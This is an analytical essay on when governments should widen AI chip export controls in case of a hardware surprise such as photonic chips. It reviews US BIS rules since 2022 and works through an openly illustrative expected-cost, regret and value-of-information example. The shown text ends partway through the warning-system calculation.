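# When to widen AI hardware controls: real options, regret and robust decision making under technological surprise

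## The timing problem and a worked example

Compute governance means steering AI development by regulating the chips, chipmaking tools and data centres it needs. The main working example is a set of export controls, aimed chiefly at China, that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in October 2022 and has revised every year since. The controls have force because nearly all of the best AI chips come from a few very advanced factories, which depend on machines from a handful of suppliers. If competitive AI hardware ever came from somewhere else, a government that wanted to keep its influence would have to widen the controls to cover the new hardware and the tools for making it.

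Deciding when to widen controls is hard because acting early burdens research and trade in technologies that may never matter for AI, while by the time a late decision is made, the equipment and know-how may already have spread. Economists and decision theorists have developed several methods for such choices, including the value of information, real options, minimax regret and robust decision making. No published study appears to apply all of them to AI hardware controls, so the numerical example below is invented, and its figures are illustrative rather than estimates.

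### Why hardware gives regulators a hold

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with hardware by comparing it with other inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Nobody can take back a published method, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it.

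Regulators can also find and count chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that draw industrial amounts of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Because chips have measurable specifications, a rule can set its threshold in operations per second.

For export controls, though, the most important property of advanced chips is how few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of chipmaking, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and no longer matches any length on the chip.) TSMC in turn relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of very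 short wavelength. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. NIPP (2024), a US policy institute, identified Intel, Samsung and TSMC as the only companies with factories able to make modern graphics processors, the usual AI chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could together keep China dependent on imported chips for high-end AI for some time, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the essential lithography equipment.

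A leading-edge fab is a factory that makes the most advanced digital chips, using tools from a handful of suppliers. The controls rely on these fabs as a chokepoint, which also keeps the controls narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, so a rule about those chips leaves almost all other computing unaffected. A rule about older factories would be broader, because they make chips for many kinds of ordinary products.

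The hold is looser than this account suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, spotting diversion through third countries, and stopping a barred customer from renting computing power or pooling weaker chips. The fab chokepoint is also incomplete. Chinese firms have learned to print finer patterns with older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing each layer several times. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, this method reduces the share of working chips and raises their cost. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, nonetheless expect those machines to be able to print millions of high-end chip dies in 2026.

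That leak in the existing system is serious, but the product is still a conventional digital chip. To fix the leak, Fedasiuk and Torres propose more of the same kind of control, in which the United States and its allies would restrict the sale and upgrading of older lithography machines. The timing problem is worse when the hardware itself is different.

### What the controls would miss

A hardware surprise here means the arrival of competitive AI hardware that manufacturers can make without leading-edge fabs. Candidates include photonic chips, which compute with light; analogue chips, which represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages instead of bits; and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain.

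Photonics shows why advanced chip factories might stop mattering. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that photonic processors are promising for matrix multiplication, which makes up over 90% of the work when a neural network runs. Their makers do not need EUV machines. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported a part-optical, all-analogue chip called ACCEL that handles certain computer-vision tasks 3,000 times faster than a top graphics processor, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC reportedly made it on a decades-old 180-nanometre process. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, a definition in the US chip subsidy rules, already counts a 28-nanometre logic chip as legacy technology.

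Some of the other examples are weaker than they look. The US firm Lightmatter claims to beat Nvidia's A100 on some AI tasks using photonics made on a 90-nanometre process, but it pairs them with 12-nanometre electronics. Those electronics are more advanced than the US control threshold of roughly 16 to 14 nanometres. A hybrid machine may therefore still be subject to the chokepoint through its electronics, even if its optical components avoid it.

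Would the present rules reach such hardware? The control-list entry for AI chips, in the wording of Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units". It measures them by total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

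A chip that performs 150 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest category if its performance density (the score divided by chip area) is 5.92 or more.

The 4,800 test does not depend on how a chip is made, so a powerful enough digital chip from an old production line would meet it. The test is harder to apply to hardware that does not work in bits. The entry gives no method for assigning a bit length to a beam of light, and it is debatable whether a photonic multiplier is a "digital processing unit". The entry's list of examples does include in-memory processors, some of which are analogue, so an official could argue that a photonic multiplier qualifies too. The density test has a more definite gap, because its area counts only logic dies with non-planar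 transistors, the three-dimensional kind introduced at around 16 nanometres. For a chip made entirely on an older process, the area is zero and the ratio is undefined.

The controls rely on the production process partly because customers can misstate what a chip will do, and a contract manufacturer often cannot tell from the design. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore preferred measures such as the process generation, which the manufacturer can verify at once. It told manufacturers to presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. This test makes the rule enforceable for ordinary chips, but it raises no such presumption for a planar chip made on an older process, such as 28 or 180 nanometres.

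A chip rule does little if a rival makes the hardware at home with its own tools. The remaining obstacle is the control on toolmaking, which also centres on leading-edge fabs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) described its controls as calibrated to affect advanced chip production without significantly affecting commercial supply chains worldwide. That is sensible if advanced AI needs advanced chips, but it leaves the tools for a 180-nanometre line largely uncontrolled.

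The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often moved the boundary of its controls, mostly by changing which performance levels, destinations and customers they cover. In January, BIS (2026) relaxed its policy for China and Macau, allowing case-by-case licences for chips below both a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth limit. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, changed a date in the AI chip entry but not the definition. In November, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened the controls, requiring licences for advanced chips bound for five more countries and for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

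The record gives reason to doubt that a surprise is likely, since past challengers to digital silicon have mostly failed to displace it. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that quantum computing was distant and poorly suited to training AI, that neuromorphic chips were useful mainly for running trained models, and that optical computing was mostly speculative. *Neuromorphic Computing*, an enthusiastic 2025 overview of the field, acknowledges that neither neuromorphic chips nor photonic systems had reached widespread commercial use. CSIS put optical computing years, if not decades, away, because the processors do only a narrow range of tasks and would need new software. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China opened a photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai in June 2026, but that its director said there were still fundamental scientific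 problems to solve.

However, forecasts about chipmaking have been wrong before. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that in the 1980s experts thought optical lithography was close to its limit, at features of about one micron, and that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography as its successor. Optical lithography kept improving for decades. Later, many, including Intel, doubted that EUV would ever be commercially viable, but it became the leading-edge technology. Since the X-ray programme was itself a well-funded alternative that lost to the incumbent, this history supports a low but nonzero probability of a hardware surprise.

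Sastry and colleagues add that better hardware might not reduce the importance of compute governance, because AI would still need large amounts of computing power. This is partly right, since inspectors could still find a huge photonic data centre. But supply would no longer be concentrated, and export controls depend on that concentration more than on anything else.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can still change a technology's course but knows too little about its possible harms to justify the effort. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). By then, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and they defend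 it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, checks the dilemma against several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from absolute. Regulators have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. If a new and poorly understood industrial process emits a known pollutant, for example, the regulator still knows what to measure and limit. Regulators have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where understanding was incomplete but competent operators ran the dangerous equipment at a limited number of facilities. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond, and broad, loosely defined capabilities.

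AI hardware falls between these groups. AI in general looks like one of the hard cases, a broad capability with effects that are difficult to trace. Hardware is easier, because anyone who accepts the reasons for controlling large amounts of digital computing power has much the same reasons for controlling large amounts of photonic computing power. The main unknown is whether photonic hardware will ever compete with digital. A regulator can therefore work out much of the response beforehand, which is harder when the nature of the harm is unknown.

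Control is harder here than with conventional chips. Older factories are common, and China has plenty of them; CSIS judged 28-nanometre production well within its domestic abilities. Warning may also come late. CSIS expects China to conceal important breakthroughs until they are mature, so the United States might learn of them only one to two years afterwards. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulation usually lags behind innovation and then catches up, and that this pattern counts as success only if no sudden or irreversible damage happens in the meantime. Late rules can still reduce pollution from cars already on the road, but they may not be able to reduce the problem posed by a rival's new hardware industry.

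### The example

Suppose that a regulator must choose once, today, without knowing whether a hardware surprise will come. It has three options:

- Broaden now: extend the controls to alternative hardware and its tools before anyone has seen a surprise.
- Wait: leave the controls as they are and respond only after a surprise, with nothing prepared.
- Prepare: draft the wider rule and secure the legal power now, but do not bring the rule into force.

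This example assumes a 5% chance of a surprise over the period the choice covers. Both this figure and the losses below are illustrative. The losses are in arbitrary units and include everything the regulator cares about, from reduced trade to damage to security.

| Option | Cost if a surprise comes | Cost if none comes | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broaden now | 30 | 20 | 20.5 |
| Wait | 200 | 0 | 10.0 |
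| Prepare | 82 | 2 | 6.0 |

Each entry can be read as a cost incurred in either case plus a loss incurred only if the surprise comes. Broadening costs 20 in burdens on trade and research, and a further 10 if the surprise comes, since no control is perfect. Waiting costs nothing unless the surprise comes, but then the regulator has to design controls from scratch while the hardware spreads, at a cost of 200. Preparing costs 2 for lawyers and engineers. If the surprise comes, the regulator still acts after the event, but much sooner, and loses another 80. Experience with chip controls since 2022 gives some idea of what such costs look like, but figures like 20 or 200 can't be derived from it.

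The expected cost of an option is the average of its two costs, each weighted by its probability:

- Broaden now: 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 20 = 20.5
- Wait: 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 0 = 10
- Prepare: 0.05 × 82 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.0

Preparing has the lowest expected cost of the three options. Broadening now has the highest, twice that of waiting, even though waiting exposes the regulator to by far the worst outcome in the table.

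Few people would defend exactly 5%, so it is more useful to ask how high the probability must be before the choice changes. Call it *p*. The expected costs are then 20 + 10*p* for broadening, 200*p* for waiting and 2 + 80*p* for preparing. Setting them equal in pairs gives the break-even probabilities:

- Broadening beats waiting when 20 + 10*p* < 200*p*, so when *p* > 20/190, about 10.5%.
- Preparing beats waiting when 2 + 80*p* < 200*p*, so when *p* > 2/120, about 1.7%.
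- Broadening beats preparing when 20 + 10*p* < 2 + 80*p*, so when *p* > 18/70, about 25.7%.

In each fraction, the numerator is the extra amount that the more cautious option costs if nothing happens. The denominator is that same amount plus what the cautious option saves if the surprise comes. Multiplying every cost in the table by ten would leave the three percentages unchanged, because only the ratio matters.

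Waiting therefore has the lowest expected cost when the probability is below 1.7%, preparing does between 1.7% and 25.7%, and broadening does above that. The 10.5% figure matters only to a regulator that cannot prepare or has not considered preparing. At a probability of 15%, a regulator that considered only waiting and broadening would broaden now, at an expected cost of 21.5, compared with 14 for preparing.

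Among other simplifications, the example has a single decision date, whereas a real regulator can wait a year, see how the technology develops and choose again. That flexibility is part of the value of preparing or waiting, and the table does not include it.

It also assumes that the 5% probability stays the same whichever option the regulator picks, but rivals react to controls. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further controls on computing hardware are likely to strengthen adversary countries' incentive to develop an alternative computing ecosystem, and Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about a Chinese supply chain free of US involvement. If so, broadening controls now could raise the probability of the event they are meant to guard against. Broadening could also lower that probability by keeping useful tools from rivals.

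Analysts who agree on the probability of a surprise can still recommend opposite policies if they disagree about the other numbers. Suppose one analyst thinks the losses from a surprise are ten times larger, while the costs of drafting and of burdened trade stay the same. The surprise column becomes 120 for broadening, 2,000 for waiting and 802 for preparing. At the same 5%, broadening now has the lowest expected cost, at 25, compared with 42 for preparing and 100 for waiting. A second analyst thinks wider controls would hardly work, because so many of the older tools are already in China, and puts the surprise costs at 150 after broadening and 170 after preparing. Waiting then has the lowest expected cost, at 10, compared with 10.4 for preparing and 26.5 for broadening.

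## What acting too early and too late has cost

US chip export controls since October 2022 provide some evidence about acting both too early and too late. US companies have lost customers because of the controls, and in 2025 the government issued a very broad rule that it never enforced. The government has also left gaps open for a year or more, which Chinese companies used to buy chips and tools, or to rent computing power, that later rules restricted. These cases all involve conventional digital chips, so they are an imperfect guide to the losses a hardware surprise would cause.

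### The October 2022 rule

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, divide the rule into five parts:

- Suppliers anywhere need a licence to send leading-edge AI chips, or electronics containing them, to China, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. This applies to foreign-made chips too, because every chip factory uses some US equipment.
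- US toolmakers need a licence to sell China certain machines for making advanced logic chips, the kind that do the processing.
- US citizens and companies need a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, for example by repairing equipment. For logic chips, the line is at 16/14 nanometres.
- Suppliers need a licence to send China US parts, software or technology for building chipmaking equipment of any generation.
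- Suppliers need a licence to send foreign-made items that depend on US technology to Chinese supercomputer projects or to 28 listed companies.

Some of these controls already affect alternative hardware. The restriction on inputs for chipmaking equipment covers every generation, so it hinders Chinese firms that want to build tools for older production lines, though it does not stop them buying finished tools for those lines. Rasser and Wolf also point out that the United States and its allies have long banned exports to China of technology and other items needed to make optical and neural computers. A government that wanted wider controls could therefore build on some existing law.

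The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into force without first asking for comments because it considered the matter urgent. Companies later complained that the rule was confusing, and one commenter warned that firms unsure of its meaning would refuse lawful sales to be safe. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS accepted that a six-month delay would have helped companies adjust, but argued that it would also have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS was defending its own decision, but Chinese companies' later purchases make its argument believable.

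### Lost customers and lost sales

The best evidence on costs to US companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, April 2024, revised February 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. It covers an older kind of control than the October 2022 rule. Under the older kind, BIS puts named foreign organisations on a list and restricts US companies' sales to them.

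Three such lists named 732 Chinese organisations, 92 of which appeared in a database of business relationships. The study compared US suppliers of newly listed customers with other US exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before the listing to three years after. If the two groups move together before the listing and separate afterwards, the listing is the likely cause. The study found no sign that customer relationships had begun to diverge before the listing.

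The study measured the effect on share prices around 250 listing announcements between 2010 and 2022. It used each supplier's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return predicted from wider market movements. In the 20 days after an announcement, affected suppliers had an average abnormal return of -2.5%, a loss of $857 million per company. Multiplying that loss by the 156 affected suppliers gives the study's headline figure of about $130 billion.

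The companies' accounts and staffing also worsened relative to similar firms:

| Measure | Estimated effect on affected US suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Earnings before interest and tax | Lower by 25% of their average level |
| Cash flow | Lower by 20% of its average level |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital expenditure | No significant change |

Banks also lent these companies less, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods.

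The $130 billion is the total loss of market value from listings over more than a decade, not an annual cost, and it reflects what investors expect to lose in future. The estimates in the table depend on which listings are counted. When BIS had listed the same customer several times, the study kept the case only if the first listing had produced the largest fall in the supplier's share price. This removed 17 of 156 cases and could make the effects look larger, though the study reports similar but noisier results when all the cases are included.

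The effects spread well beyond the listed customers, which may be the study's most useful finding for a regulator considering wider controls. Affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. The study's suggested explanation is that suppliers feared further controls or that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. The suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. If a rule on older chipmaking tools had the same effect, it would cost more than its text implied, because those tools have so many ordinary buyers.

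A common worry is that lost sales also reduce research spending, which would weaken the industry the controls are supposed to protect. The study supports this only indirectly. Affected companies had less profit and cash to fund research. Their capital expenditure held steady, but it mostly covers buildings and equipment, so it does not establish what happened to research budgets.

Rasser and Wolf report that in 2022 ASM International, a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML, expected its sales in China to fall by 40%. China provided about 16% of its revenue of roughly $1.7 billion, so the expected loss was about $110 million, or 6% of the total. But five leading toolmakers together sold $38 billion of products and services in China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Applied Materials, an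 American company directly subject to the 2022 rule, still earned 36% of its 2024 revenue in China. These companies may have sold less than they would have without the controls, but their total sales alone don't measure that loss.

Chinese buyers adapted to the controls faster than their American suppliers did. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies listed under US export controls replaced US suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already supplied them also earned more after the listings, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. Some of the business US firms lost therefore went to their competitors, and losing it did little for US security.

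### A broad rule that the government withdrew

The closest case to broadening controls now is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. The rule also added controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced AI models, but only if their developers kept the weights private.

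Chip companies and US partners and allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, 18 months later. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which provisions still applied, because some provisions had restated earlier BIS guidance. The repeal removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made advanced chips.

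The government never enforced the rule, so we can't use the case to estimate what worldwide licensing would have cost. The rule still led to legal work, uncertainty and friction with allies, and nobody appears to have added up these burdens. The episode does show that a government can stop a broad control quickly, so a regulator that broadened controls too early might incur only part of the expected burden before changing course.

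The AI Diffusion Rule is a less clear case of acting too early. The rule that repealed it also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there would divert them. The original rule would have required licences for those countries from 15 May 2025, about 18 months earlier. Critics can argue that it was far too broad, and supporters that the government dropped a useful part of it too soon. To decide between them, one would need to know how many chips buyers diverted in those 18 months, and there is no reliable public count.

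### Chips and tools that late controls missed

The first gap in the October 2022 rule was its definition of a controlled chip, which covered only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Fortune (2023) describes as designed for the Chinese market to get round the rule. The main change Nvidia made was to slow the connections between chips.

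Chinese companies bought these chips in large numbers. *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), an Inquirer Technology article citing the Financial Times, reported in August that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed $5 billion of orders, including $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s due for delivery that year. BIS changed the definition in October 2023, and Nvidia said the new restrictions applied immediately to the A800 and H800. By then, according to Fortune, Chinese companies had placed orders worth more than $5 billion for 2024, though this figure may overlap with the August one. BIS closed the gap in about a year, in time to threaten the 2024 orders but too late to stop most of the 2023 deliveries.

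Chinese companies also rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips ahead of a possible US ban they expected. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that they ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of 2025. The H20 was a later product, so its sales are not evidence about the 2022 thresholds, but they suggest that the agency was right to worry about stockpiling. However, some of this demand would have existed without any threat of a ban, and the chips ordered were not necessarily delivered.

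The delay over tools had a different cause, which was the time needed to reach agreement with allies. In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf warned that ASM International and Japan's Tokyo Electron could make substitutes for the restricted American tools within months. The US Commerce Secretary expected an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments to take up to nine months. Japan's wider controls began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, so Chinese chipmakers had most of a year to buy tools from Dutch and Japanese companies.

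The available totals do not separate out what they bought in that period. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on tool sales to China, found that most of ASML's dry lithography machines went there in both 2023 and 2024, as did most of its immersion machines in 2024. (Immersion machines print finer patterns by passing light through a layer of water.) The 2024 sales came after the allied controls had begun, so they reflect narrow coverage as well as delay. The 66% rise in the five suppliers' sales compares a whole year mostly before the October 2022 rule with a whole year entirely after the allied rules.

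ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that the committee found no breach of the law in the $38 billion of purchases. Differences between the US, Dutch and Japanese rules let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. The Standard's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers. A regulator can thus act both too early and too late, as the United States imposed costs on its own companies by acting before its allies, while China could still obtain many of the tools because the allies acted later.

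### Four years of remote access

The longest delay concerned computing power that Chinese companies rented rather than bought. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. Rasser and Wolf pointed out the gap two months after the October 2022 rule.

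In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required Chinese buyers of certain newly licensed chips to screen remote users. It also limited each product's shipments to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to US customers. These conditions did not cover data centres elsewhere, which BIS did not address until the rule of 19 November 2026, more than four years after the first chip controls.

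Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also uses for individual chips. A chip that just meets the main control threshold scores 4,800, so the limit works out as:

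12,000,000 ÷ 4,800 = 2,500 chips

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are more powerful. About 570 are enough if each has a score of 21,000, the level below which BIS now considers licences for China case by case. The roughly 100,000 A800s that Chinese companies ordered for 2023, each with a score of about 5,000, would together total about 40 times the threshold.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one system over several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs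 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Companies could still respond to the threshold as they did to the 2022 chip definition. A Chinese company might rent fewer than 12 million units from each of several unconnected providers, although that would work poorly for training one large model. It will not be clear for some time whether this happens on a large scale.

No reliable public total appears to exist for the computing power Chinese companies rented abroad before the rule, so the harm from this delay is the least certain of all. It could be larger than the harm from the A800 sales, or much smaller.

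### What later action can undo

Irreversibility means that a cost or loss is one that later action cannot undo. The cases since 2022 include irreversible losses from both early and late action, along with others that a government can limit or partly repair:

| Loss | Usual cause | What a later change of policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work and sales already lost | Early or broad control | Stop further losses, but not recover past ones |
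| Customers who have found other suppliers | Early or broad control | Allow sales again, though customers may return slowly or never |
| Allied governments' trust | Early or broad control | Rebuild it gradually |
| Chips and tools already delivered | Late or narrow control | Restrict spare parts, repairs and upgrades, but not recall the machines |
| Know-how gained from using them | Late or narrow control | Almost nothing |
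| Rented computing power | Late or narrow control | End future access within months, but not erase models already trained |

The ban on US support shows how a regulator can limit the damage from tools it failed to control in time. Chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, so Rasser and Wolf expected the ban to affect production lines already running in China. Its effect was limited because Dutch and Japanese engineers working for non-US companies could still repair the same machines. It would also do little about older tools that Chinese firms can maintain themselves, and those tools matter most in a hardware surprise.

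Withdrawing an early control would not undo all its effects. The clearest example is a Chinese supplier that grew because its customers could no longer buy from American companies. If the US government later lifted the control, that supplier would still have its factories, staff and customers. Premature controls can therefore cause a permanent loss of influence, even though permanent loss is usually the argument against acting late.

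### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters of the controls argue that they slowed China at an important moment. Rasser and Wolf wrote in 2022 that China had fallen well short of the chip production targets it set in 2015, and that money alone would not supply the tools, components and skills it lacked. The House committee likewise concluded from China's large purchases in 2024 that the country's chip industry still relied on foreign equipment.

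Critics reply that the controls gave China a stronger reason to end its reliance on US technology. Crosignani and colleagues cite research by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that US controls had boosted Chinese innovation aimed at reducing that dependence. They add that the recent successes of Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek raise doubts about whether the controls protect the US lead. Rasser and Wolf accepted that companies might develop chips and equipment free of US content, and called this a calculated risk.

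Both sides could be right, because controls could delay China by several years and still leave it more self-sufficient at the end. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive should value the delay highly, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades should worry more about substitution. China's tool purchases support both views, since they are evidence that it still needed foreign equipment and that it was building the capacity to need less.

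Measuring the effect of the controls properly requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Researchers can make such estimates for companies and for trade. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with similar unaffected ones. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared changes in US exports of controlled products to China with changes in exports to other countries between 2017 and 2021, before the main chip controls. But similar methods cannot show how advanced China's AI hardware would be without the chip controls, because there is no comparable country that did not face them.

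Economic models can fill part of this gap, though their conclusions depend on which benefits they include. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* models when a country gains from imposing export controls alone. In that model, a government that cares only about consumption has no reason to impose them, so the case for controls depends on how much weight the government gives to national security. Another model, cited by Crosignani and colleagues, suggests that comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise welfare in the country that imposes them.

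### Why the record does not fix the 20 and 200

In the worked example, broadening now costs 20 if no surprise comes, and waiting costs 200 if one does. If the $130 billion from the New York Fed study replaced the 20, the 200 would become $1.3 trillion. No study in this record shows whether responding late to a hardware surprise would cost that much or less.

The $130 billion is not a good estimate for the 20 either, because it comes from restrictions on named customers, whereas wider controls would cover types of hardware and the tools for making them. The cost could be much higher if the rule restricted general-purpose tools for older chips, or much lower if it covered only equipment made specially for photonic processors.

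The sales that late controls missed are an even weaker basis for the 200. The $1 billion that Chinese companies agreed to pay for A800s was revenue for an American company, and the harm to US security could have been far greater or far smaller. The past gaps were also easier to close than one opened by a hardware surprise would be. BIS could close them by changing the definition of a controlled chip, because the best chips still came from a few firms within its reach. If China could make competitive hardware in its own older factories, the same change would achieve much less.

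The record is more useful on how long a response takes. Changing the chip thresholds took about a year, bringing in the Dutch and Japanese governments took nearly as long, and dealing with remote access took more than four years. BIS took this long even though it already had chip controls in force or, in the first weeks, was just introducing them. A regulator with nothing prepared before a surprise would probably take at least a year to respond, but nobody knows how much harm a year's delay would do.

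That uncertainty is large enough to change the choice. Suppose waiting would cost 100 after a surprise instead of 200, with every other number in the example unchanged. Broadening would then beat waiting only if the probability of a surprise were above 20/90, or about 22%, up from 10.5%. At the assumed 5%, waiting would have an expected cost of 5, lower than the 6 for preparing.

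## What it is worth to learn before acting

A regulator that doesn't know how likely a hardware surprise is could pay to learn more before choosing. It might hire engineers to test photonic chips or set up a unit to follow hardware research in China. The value of information is how much learning something before choosing lowers the expected cost, so it is also the most worth paying for such work.

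Statisticians and decision analysts developed this idea, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces three versions of it. In 1959 Robert Schlaifer measured the benefit in money, in 1961 he and Howard Raiffa measured it in utility, and in 1967 Ronald Howard measured it as the highest price a decision maker should pay for the information. The three versions agree if the decision maker is neutral about risk, meaning that a certain loss of 10 is exactly as bad as a 5% chance of losing 200. The worked example assumes this, but a regulator that especially feared the loss of 200 might value the same information more or less.

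### The formulas

Write *C(a, s)* for the cost of option *a* if state *s* occurs, and E for an average weighted by probability. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, credit the basic formula to Raiffa and Schlaifer:

value of perfect information = min over *a* of E[*C(a, s)*] − E[min over *a* of *C(a, s)*]

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. In the first, the regulator averages each option's cost over the possible states and then picks the option with the lowest average. The second term takes the lowest cost in each state, since the regulator learns the state before choosing, and then averages those costs over the states.

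Real information is imperfect. Suppose that the regulator sees a signal *y*, such as a laboratory result or an intelligence report, which makes some states more likely without settling the matter. Then:

value of imperfect information = min over *a* of E[*C(a, s)*] − E over *y* of (min over *a* of E[*C(a, s)* given *y*])

No study can be worth more than perfect information. The value of perfect information is therefore useful to calculate first, because a regulator can reject any study that costs more than that without estimating how accurate the study would be.

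Neither value can be negative if the information is free, since the regulator could always ignore it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. The proof also shows that information is worth nothing when every possible result would lead to the same choice.

For instance, suppose that the regulator can only broaden now or wait, and that a study of photonics will move its estimate of the probability from 5% to either 3% or 7%, with equal chances. Broadening is better only above 10.5%, so the regulator will wait in either case. The expected cost of waiting will be 6 or 14, which averages to 10, the same as before the study, so the study doesn't make the regulator better off.

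### Perfect foresight and a warning system

With only these two options and a 5% probability of a surprise, the regulator's best choice is to wait, at an expected cost of 10. If it knew whether a surprise was coming, it would broaden the controls only when one was, at a cost of 30, and otherwise wait at no cost. Its expected cost would be 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so perfect foresight is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

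Now suppose that the regulator can set up a warning system that catches 80% of surprises and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where none is coming. These rates are as illustrative as the costs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a surprise after each signal:

- After an alarm: (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 = 29.6%
- After silence: (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.01 ÷ 0.865 = 1.2%

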